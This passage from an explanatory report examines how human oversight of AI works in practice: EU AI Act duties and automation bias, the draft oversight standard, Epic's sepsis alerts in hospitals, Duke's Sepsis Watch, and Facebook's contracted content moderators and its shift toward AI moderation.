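Even if a court accepted this reading, it would need evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that legal cases usually concern one decision or a few, and that a single decision rarely shows that automation bias played a role. A recruiter who approves one unfair rejection might have made the same mistake without the software. If careful reviewers accept 10% of wrong outputs and over-reliant ones accept 30%, one acceptance could come from either kind of reviewer. Over 50 wrong outputs, the expected numbers of acceptances are 5 and 15, which are much easier to tell apart, but this comparison requires someone to know which outputs were wrong.

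That knowledge may not exist. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider's fairness rule requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the list fails the rule. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context and judges' intuition. If the overseer leaves the list alone, it is therefore unclear whether she has made a mistake, let alone whether the software caused it.

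Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only viable kind of proof for now. A psychologist could review what the overseers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for lapses of attention. If someone had kept a log, 200 approvals at four seconds each would suggest such lapses.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether a lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a provider and a deployer could both meet their duties under the AI Act, with fully aware overseers, and the result could still count as an automated decision under the GDPR.

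Some systems may be exempt from the oversight duties. A provider can assess for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, and no authority reviews that assessment before the system goes on sale. One ground for the exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system whatever its provider intended. They would require providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

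### The draft standard on human oversight

Technical standards could clarify some of what the articles leave vague. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. If a high-risk system conforms to one of these standards, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The presumption concerns the system, so it would do little to show that a hospital had trained enough nurses.

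The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN sells the text from €105.20. Only the contents page is free, and it lists the subjects the draft covers but not its requirements.

Several headings in DIN's contents page concern the boundary between the two organisations. Clause 5.4 covers oversight measures that deployers implement, with subsections on the conditions for using them and on "limitations on residual risk". The second subsection heading suggests a limit on how much risk a provider may leave for its customers' staff to handle. Article 14 doesn't explicitly set such a limit. Clause 5.5, which takes up less than a page, has one subsection on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Other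 headings cover the time available for a reaction, overload, training material and the instructions for use.

A requirement to test for automation bias would go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness of it. The results would depend on who took part and under what conditions. The draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, the page about it from BSI, the British standards body. A vendor that runs the test with its own testers may learn little about how automation bias affects a tired recruiter at one of its customers.

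The wider standards programme is well behind schedule. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by late October 2026. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

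National authorities can offer advice for use until the harmonised standards arrive, as Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) did in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). The Commission also plans guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines it has already adopted for providers and deployers cover the Act's separate transparency rules, not oversight.

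The Commission has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete before using them. The draft comes with a notice on how this assessment relates to the provider's obligations, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, those deployers will have to use it and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

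## What happens when hospitals buy alerts from software vendors?

American hospitals split oversight with software vendors long before the EU wrote its rules. The best-documented case concerns sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and doctors find it hard to recognise early.

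### What Epic built and what each hospital chose

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospitals use to store notes, test results and prescriptions. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic developed and checked the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

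The score is of little use until the hospital has made some decisions of its own:

- It sets the threshold for an alert. A low threshold catches more patients with sepsis and raises more false alarms.
- It chooses who receives the alert. Epic's position is that each type of user needs a different threshold. A rapid response team, which goes to patients anywhere in the hospital, may want to check many people, while ward doctors and nurses need fewer false alarms.
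- It decides what the recipient must do, such as examine the patient or call a doctor, and how long the alert stays quiet after someone has dealt with it.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They studied about 38,500 stays by more than 27,000 adults at the university's own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

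The model raised so many false alarms mainly because most patients don't have sepsis. It correctly gave no alert in 83% of the nearly 36,000 stays without sepsis, but the other 17% produced about 6,100 false alarms, compared with about 840 correct alerts.

Staff would have to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis if they examined each patient only at the model's first alert. They would have to examine 109 if they responded to each alert, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe. Many of the correct alerts also added little to what staff already knew. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

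The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Much of this gap came from different ideas of what the model should predict. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by predicting what clinicians already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its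 definition.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had studied a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before real use. It called their threshold low, suitable for a rapid response team but not for ward doctors and nurses. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula. Epic presented the 183 patients as a success, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

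The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's hospital had adopted that threshold itself, and it was within the range that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it was already missing. The AUC would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Epic's point about tuning is stronger. The researchers had not calibrated the model to Michigan's patients, as Epic complained in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Patients differ between hospitals, and a later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at those with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to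 predict depends on hospital factors*.

If a model works well only after tuning, someone has to tune it and check the result. Epic expected its customers to do this, but a customer could reasonably choose a threshold from the range Epic suggested and assume it would work. A contract could settle who is responsible. So could a pair of safety standards, one for makers and one for users, as England has.

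### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021 and switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and a hospital can train it on data from its own past patients.

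The 2021 figures therefore describe the original model, which more than 100 health care organisations were still using in August 2025, by Epic's count. By the same count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these numbers in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, their test of the revision.

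Wong, who also led the 2021 study, worked with new co-authors and analyzed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
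| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model did better than the original on the same patients, at every site and every threshold. The original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But with the revised model, staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

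The thresholds in the table show why one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluating the model and expects each health system to then choose its own threshold. A hospital that skips this step could get far more alerts than its staff can handle, or far fewer than its patients need.

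The last row of the table shows how a hospital's routines can affect the vendor's product. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available, because those scores vary too much. How many patients this affects depends on how quickly the hospital takes and processes blood samples. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and without a complete blood count, so the model could not reliably predict their sepsis beforehand.

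Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognised didn't count as a missed case. This is an important limitation, which they acknowledge. They also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Other hospitals have tested the revised model silently, with its scores hidden from staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three definitions of sepsis at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Among 198,494 encounters there were 5,832, 3,881 or 2,366 cases of sepsis, depending on the definition, and the AUC was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94 respectively. A vendor and a hospital that use different definitions can therefore get different results for the same model, even if both measure it correctly.

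The hospitals in this study also did part of the builder's work. Epic chose the model's structure and inputs, while Mass General Brigham matched those inputs to the data in its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. If such a model goes wrong, it may be harder to tell who made the mistake.

Three hospitals near Boston tested a version without local training. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways, both with a threshold of 25. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Judging the model's predictions hour by hour lowered the AUC to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts to 24 for every true one. The hourly method is probably closer to what nurses experience,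 since they have to deal with alerts as they arrive.

Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and muting can then hide the later, correct alert. But Wong and colleagues recommend muting, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their own simulation. The two findings are compatible because muting can reduce the number of alerts staff have to deal with even if the remaining alerts work less well. The Boston figures may be unusually low, since similar methods gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 in the studies of locally trained models.

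### What an override rate can tell a hospital

Hospitals can track the override rate, which is the share of alerts that staff dismiss. A high rate could mean that the alerts are poor or that staff have stopped paying attention, and hospitals can't tell which from the rate alone.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 alerts and 13% of them are for patients with sepsis, the share that Wong and colleagues found among flagged patients at Michigan with the revised model. A team with perfect judgement would act on those 130 alerts and dismiss the other 870. A worn-out team that dismissed 87% of alerts at random would have the same override rate, but would dismiss about 113 of the 130 alerts for patients with sepsis. At Oregon, where 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, a perfect team's override rate would be 74%, so a single target for all hospitals would make little sense.

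A reviewer could tell the two teams apart by checking dismissed alerts against the patients' later records. A sample of 100 would include no cases of sepsis for the perfect team and about 13 for the worn-out team. The reviewer would need the software's log and the patients' notes, and would have to allow for correct alerts that staff dismissed for a good reason, such as having started treatment an hour earlier.

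### When clinicians trust the software too much

Staff can also make the opposite mistake of accepting outputs they should reject, as the 27 radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment often did. This also happens outside mammography. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a biased model.

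These experiments are good for learning how people react to wrong suggestions. They are less informative about a ward where most alerts are false, because staff there get constant practice at dismissing them. On such a ward, automation bias may do more harm when the software gives no alert. In the 2021 Michigan study, sepsis occurred in 7% of all stays and in about 5% of the stays without an alert. A nurse who took a missing alert to mean that her patient was safe would have been relying on very weak evidence, and no override log would have recorded her mistake.

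### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, built its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, and organised the nurses who used it. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the project, which began in 2016. The tool went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in November 2018.

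Earlier alerts at Duke had worn staff out without improving patients' outcomes, so the team first asked who should receive the new ones, and chose the rapid response nurses. One nurse carried a tablet that listed the patients and phoned an emergency doctor about everyone who had sepsis or was at high risk. Patients went on the treatment list only after a doctor had independently confirmed that they needed treatment.

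When the team set the threshold, it agreed that one nurse should get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour. For three months before the launch, the software ran on live data while clinical leaders checked its output, including 50 high-risk cases. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and about 7 more were at high risk, which was well within what one nurse could handle.

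The nurses could also get the software changed. They had helped to design it, and after the launch they commented through a short survey on the tablet. An early version let users "snooze" a patient, which hid the patient from the screen for 12 hours. The team removed this feature so that every patient stayed visible. Relaying messages through a charge nurse proved unreliable, so the team had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers approved such changes and received weekly figures on alerts and treatment.

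This took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. A small hospital could hardly do this for every alert it needs, and Sendak and colleagues warn that hospitals without Duke's in-house skills may face additional costs.

Even with one organisation in charge, the tool disrupted how people worked. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied the project with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. In *Repairing Innovation*, they call fitting a new tool into its workplace "repair work", and they found that the rapid response nurses did most of it. This included managing the professional hierarchy, since nurses were now phoning doctors about the doctors' own patients.

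*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion when nurses phoned them about patients the software had flagged. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer when doctors asked why a patient had been flagged. Duke's clinical leaders had knowingly given up some ability to explain the model's output in return for better performance, and the nurses had to defend that choice to the doctors.

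Duke's experience shows that an organisation that controls both the software and the staffing can fit each to the other. The team could match the number of alerts to the time the nurse had, and it released a new version of the interface about two months after launch. A hospital that buys its alerts can also choose a threshold and reorganise its nurses, but it has to ask the vendor to change anything the product doesn't let it adjust.

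Sendak and colleagues report no results for patients, so their paper doesn't show that Duke's patients did better than patients at hospitals that bought Epic's model. Before the launch, 51% of the emergency department's sepsis patients received antibiotics and two important tests within three hours, and the researchers left the comparison with later patients to a future study. Elish also co-wrote that paper, so the two accounts of the project aren't fully independent.

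Duke also differed from a typical buyer in too many ways for a fair comparison. It had a different model, its own data scientists, strong support from senior managers and a tool that covered only one department at first. It still relied on a vendor, because Sepsis Watch took its data from Epic's record system every five minutes. Duke's advantage may have come from money and attention as much as from building and staffing the tool in-house.

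### The same tasks on the same vendors' systems

*A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (Ratwani, Savage and colleagues, 2018) gives better evidence of how much can vary between hospitals that buy from the same vendor. The researchers tested ordinary record systems at four health systems, two using Epic and two using Cerner, a competitor. At each site, 12 to 15 emergency doctors worked through the same six scenarios while the researchers recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens.

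For some tasks, the average time differed by a factor of nine and the number of clicks by a factor of eight. Error rates also varied from site to site:

| Task | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 16.7% | 25% |
| MRI scan | 0% | 10% |
| Lactate, a blood test used in sepsis care | 0% | 14.3% |
| Tylenol, a common painkiller | 0% | 30% |
| Taper, a drug given in gradually smaller doses | 16.7% | 50% |

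Ratwani and colleagues concluded that safety depends on both the vendor's design and how a hospital sets up its system. A vendor's usability tests before sale can't fully capture the effect of that setup, because each customer configures the product afterwards.

The exact percentages are uncertain because, with only 12 doctors at a site, one doctor's mistake changes the error rate by about eight percentage points. Some of the variation also comes from differences between the two vendors, and the tasks did not involve AI. Still, doctors at one site made errors three times as often as those at another when prescribing a tapering dose, so the same AI alert can probably also work much better in some hospitals than in others.

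### Which hospitals check what they buy

A hospital can find out how well a purchased model works by testing it on its own patients' data. Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals to see how many do. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run these checks than those that relied on vendors, probably because building and testing a model require similar skills.

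By 2024 hospitals were checking more of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, almost the same as in 2023. The shares that had evaluated all or most of their models were lower, at 71% and 57%, but they had risen from 63% and 44%. Nong's figures for 2023 are close to that last pair, so they probably leave out hospitals that had checked only a few models. The averages for 2024 conceal large differences between hospitals:

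| Type of hospital, 2024 | Checked all or most models for accuracy | Checked all or most models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |

Independent hospitals are also falling further behind. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of them that checked accuracy fell slightly, from 44% to 41%, while the share among hospitals in groups rose from 66% to 76%. Nong warned that hospitals with few resources buy off-the-shelf products that vendors may have designed for very different patients.

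Hospitals still depend heavily on the companies that supply their record systems. In 2025, 74% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from their own record vendor, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). A vendor's default settings may therefore be especially influential, because many hospitals will start from the same ones.

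The surveys may overstate how much checking takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, usually through their chief information officer, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. When Chang and colleagues asked, 21% of hospitals said they didn't know whether anyone had evaluated their models for bias.

The questions also concern the models more than the people who use them. The survey gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and a hospital can calculate both from its records without watching anyone respond to an alert. 58% of hospitals reported evaluating or monitoring all or most of their models after putting them into use, but the survey didn't ask what they monitored. Researchers have tended to focus on accuracy too. In a review that HIT Consultant cites, 95.4% of studies evaluating AI in health care measured accuracy, while 4.6% looked at deployment and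 5% used data from real patient care.

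## What happens when platforms hire contractors to moderate content?

Moderation contractors have less control over their software than hospitals do, because the platform that built it is also their client.

Facebook is the best-documented example. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how the company and its contractors divided the work. About 15,000 people then moderated Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by outside firms such as Accenture and Genpact.

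### Who controls each step

1. The platform writes the rules. More than 100 people at Facebook maintained its public standards and its internal guidelines, which left moderators as little discretion as possible. A nurse follows policies too, but the vendor of her alerts doesn't write them, and her hospital expects her to use clinical judgement.

2. The platform's software and its users choose the posts. Together they reported more than three million items a day to Facebook in 2020. The software had flagged 89% of the hate speech that Facebook acted on before any user reported it, but only 16% of the bullying. Facebook then routed posts automatically to contractors' sites. A hospital can usually adjust how many alerts its staff receive, whereas the contractor has to staff whatever queue it gets.

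3. The platform builds the review tool. At CPL Resources, a contractor in Dublin, moderators could click "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing". The last option left the post up behind a warning.

4. The contractor recruits and trains. Christopher Gray, who joined CPL in 2017, remembered eight days of cursory slide presentations. Facebook describes the training as extensive.

5. Who sets the pace is disputed. Gray said that CPL's team leaders set daily targets and expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each post, which came to 600 to 800 posts a shift. Facebook says that its contractors don't enforce quotas and that reviewers may take as long as they need.

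6. The contractor manages and supports the moderators. Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president responsible for outsourcing, said that the company didn't direct their daily work. But it did set conditions. From 2019 it required contractors to offer on-site counselling during all hours of operation.

7. The contractor's own auditors check the moderators' decisions against an accuracy goal that the platform sets.

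A moderator reviewing a reported post that is still online is a gate, because the post stays up until she decides to remove it. When software removes posts by itself, as Facebook's already did with some spam and nudity, the only person involved may be whoever hears the user's appeal, and that person is a switch.

Working conditions for a contractor's moderators can vary widely, as they did for Valera Zaicev, another CPL moderator, who reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics. In his first year he worked in Facebook's Dublin building, where he had to review 60 to 80 posts a day, or one every six to eight minutes, and could consult Facebook employees who knew the region. Then he moved to a CPL building two miles away. His target rose to 350 posts a day, which left about 80 seconds for each, and his new team leaders didn't know the local slurs or terrorist groups. He told Barrett that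 under that kind of pressure, moderators typically leave up posts that perhaps should come down.

CPL employed Zaicev in both buildings, so outsourcing alone can't explain the difference. His workload and his access to experts changed at about the same time, and either could have caused the decline he describes. The account is also one man's recollection, and he was considering a lawsuit against both companies.

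### What an audit score measures

Facebook generally set a goal of 98% accuracy for each site. The contractor's auditors calculated the score by rechecking moderators' decisions. Moderators had to choose a reason for each action from a long menu, and a wrong reason counted as an error even if the action was correct.

Moderators could dispute the errors auditors marked against them, and they called this "getting your points back". Gray once deleted an image of a motionless baby with an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor marked the deletion as an error because there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, the error stood and the image went back online.

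The score therefore measures how often a moderator and an auditor interpret the policy the same way. Clifford Jeudy, who worked for the contractor Cognizant in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. If a moderator with six errors in 100 decisions wins four disputes, his score rises from 94% to 98%, so meeting the goal can depend on how hard he argues. A former colleague of Jeudy's said the disputes led to shouting and occasionally to a fist fight.

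Chance also affects accuracy scores. If an auditor checks 50 decisions by a moderator whose true accuracy is 98%, the score has about a one in four chance of being 96% or lower. Gray and his colleague Sean Burke said CPL let them go because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s. Barrett doesn't report how many decisions those scores covered.

A score of 98% can also hide serious mistakes. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules, a moderator who makes 20 errors scores 98%. If all 20 are harmful posts that she left up, she has missed a fifth of the harmful material. If they are all harmless posts that she removed, she has caught all the harmful material but wrongly deleted about 2% of the harmless posts.

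An audit of moderators' decisions can't count the harmful posts that never reached them. To account for those posts, Meta samples what people see and estimates "prevalence", the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In early 2025, prevalence on Facebook was 0.07% to 0.08% for bullying and roughly 0.09% for violent and graphic material, according to TechRound. At 0.08%, a billion views would include 800,000 views of bullying. Prevalence complements the audit score because it covers the whole system, but it can't show whether the software or the moderators let a post through.

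Some evidence from outside the audits suggests that moderators make more errors than a 98% goal would allow. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions, most of them about posts that readers considered hateful and Facebook had left up. Facebook admitted that 22 of the decisions (45%) were mistakes. People had complained about these cases, so that rate doesn't apply to moderation in general. But Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. At three million posts a day, that is at least 300,000 daily mistakes. If Zuckerberg measured accuracy as the auditors did, which is uncertain, Gray and Burke lost their jobs for scores better than average. Seeded cases, with answers agreed in advance, would make such figures easier to compare.

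### The case for outsourcing and the case against

In 2009, Facebook still used its own moderators, a team of 12 who worked from a single page of rules. By 2010 the team couldn't keep up. Dave Willner, one of its members, recalls little debate about hiring contractors, who were cheaper and more flexible.

Chandra also told Barrett that contractors could recruit people who spoke dozens of languages, cover nearly every time zone around the clock and move staff quickly, as they did when unrest in Hong Kong and Iran led to more reports of hate speech. He compared moderation to the back-office accounting that many large companies outsource. A contractor may also know more than a platform about looking after moderators. TaskUs, which supplies moderators, has its own research division and recommends clinical support, time away from moderation and technology that limits what people have to see.

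Moderators complain about pay, pressure and poor support. *Facebook Content Moderators Take Home Minimum Wage, Anxiety, and Trauma, Report Says* (Kelleher, 2019) puts pay at Cognizant at $15 an hour, or about $28,000 a year. Gray said that CPL offered yoga and finger painting, but nothing that dealt with what he saw on his shifts. Accenture asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the work could lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The form also included a warning that the company's "wellness coach" couldn't diagnose or treat mental illness.

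Barrett accepts that the work would be disturbing whoever the employer was, but he argues that contractors tend to provide worse care and a more chaotic workplace, and that platforms could hire their own moderators around the world. Direct hiring would address Chandra's points about languages and time zones, but it would do less to address his point about moving staff quickly, and it would cost more. Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that outsourcing also gives platforms "plausible deniability". Moderators in Kenya have gone to court over who their employer is.

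Neither side's evidence is representative. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit a site, so he relied on former moderators, several of whom were suing or considering it. Chandra said that moderators he took aside on his visits told him they were proud of their work, but a contractor's employee might hesitate to complain to a vice president of the client company.

### The Scola settlement

In 2018 a former moderator, Selena Scola, sued Facebook. She had developed symptoms of PTSD after nine months of viewing images of rape, murder and suicide. Other moderators joined the case. According to Simpluris, they argued that Facebook hadn't followed safety standards it had helped to draft, which included changing the size, colour, sound and resolution of disturbing material.

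Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators. It denied liability, and the court gave the settlement final approval on 14 July 2021, according to Top Class Actions. The money was for more than 14,000 people in four states, but the settlement's changes to working conditions covered all moderation for Facebook in the United States, according to the moderators' lawyer, Williams, in *Three Brave Content Moderators Take On Facebook On Behalf Of Thousands*.

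Among other changes, Facebook promised that its own review tool would mute sound by default and show videos in black and white, according to an article from The Verge reprinted by IPS News (2020). Facebook was to give these features to 80% of moderators by the end of 2020 and to the rest in 2021.

Other changes concerned the people using the tool:

- Moderators who saw graphic material every day would get weekly one-to-one coaching from a licensed mental health professional.
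- Anyone in a crisis would have access to a licensed counsellor within 24 hours.
- Contractors would have to screen applicants for emotional resilience.
- They would also have to tell moderators how to report a contractor that broke Facebook's workplace standards.

Few legal agreements have changed both an interface and the working conditions of the people who use it. This one could because Facebook was the contractors' client and could impose terms on them. A court that ordered a software vendor to improve its alerts could not change the nurses' working conditions through the vendor. The duty to explain how to report a contractor is especially useful because it lets moderators reach the platform without going through their employer.

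The terms in The Verge's article don't mention accuracy goals or the number of posts per shift. A moderator could therefore have quieter sound, a greyer screen and a weekly coaching session, and still have less than a minute for each post. Williams's firm later brought a similar case against YouTube. In 2022 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement worth about $4.3 million, plus about $3.9 million in other measures.

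### Do altered images protect moderators?

Greyscale and blurring should make an image less upsetting, but they could also hide details a moderator needs. Two early experiments tested this trade-off.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact in Content Moderation Workers* (Ramakrishnan, 2019), a study published by Google, tested both effects on people doing real reviews and measured their work before and after the change. Reviewers felt more positive and did their jobs as well as before, according to the summary in *HateBuffer* (2025), which applies the same idea to hateful text. However, they had trouble making out blurred images, as *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes. The real setting is a strength of the study, but a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence, since an easier batch of images could also have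 improved reviewers' mood.

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared six designs for moderating images, using workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. A heavier fixed blur made people less accurate. Designs that started with a blurred image and let the moderator reveal what she needed reduced the emotional impact without making her slower or less accurate. This suggests builders should let moderators control the blur.

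These participants did a short task, whereas Gray reviewed hundreds of posts a day for nine months. Neither experiment can show whether altered images prevent PTSD, and researchers are still studying the question. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, note that access to such tools varies and that moderators feel the tools make it harder to work accurately.

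That feeling makes sense in a workplace with strict targets. If uncovering part of an image takes three seconds, a moderator who does it for 700 posts spends 35 minutes of her shift on it. She may also fear losing audit points over a detail she didn't uncover. A protective feature that worked in an experiment could go unused unless the contractor allows time for it and the platform accepts some effect on the scores.

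### What platforms have to publish in Europe

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures at least every six months. Under Article 42, they must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and their qualifications, training and support. They must also report indicators of accuracy for each language, but only for automated moderation. These figures don't show how often human moderators catch the software's mistakes, and Article 42 doesn't require platforms to separate their own employees from contractors' staff.

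Barrett's figures allow a rough comparison of users per moderator in Burmese and across all of Facebook's languages. In 2020 Facebook had one moderator for about every 160,000 users worldwide. In Myanmar it had 23 million users and, by then, more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators, or up to 230,000 users for each. A few years earlier, when the country's military and its allies were driving out the Rohingya minority, Facebook had no more than a few Burmese-speaking moderators. If it had five, each would have covered 4.6 million users, based on the later figure of 23 million, though the audience was probably smaller then.

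Article 42 wouldn't reveal a shortage of Burmese-speaking moderators, because Burmese isn't an EU language. In 2020 Facebook's moderators understood just over 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100. They used translation software for the rest.

The EU figures may also miss some changes within Europe. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August that TikTok and Meta had laid off hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain and moved part of the work elsewhere. Because platforms count moderators by language under Article 42, a platform could replace a team in Spain with Spanish speakers in another country and report the same number. The new team might have different pay, training and knowledge of local politics.

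### Replacing contractors with AI

Platforms moderated with far fewer people in March 2020, when the pandemic sent moderators home. Facebook's software, which was meant to stop profiteering, flagged posts by volunteers making masks for doctors and nurses. The large language models that platforms use now are much better at interpreting context, so this episode is weak evidence of how they perform.

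Meta reported in 2025 that AI models were doing better than people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. The models were also removing apparently harmless posts from moderators' queues. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms, Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy the new AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would still guide the process, according to Social Media Today.

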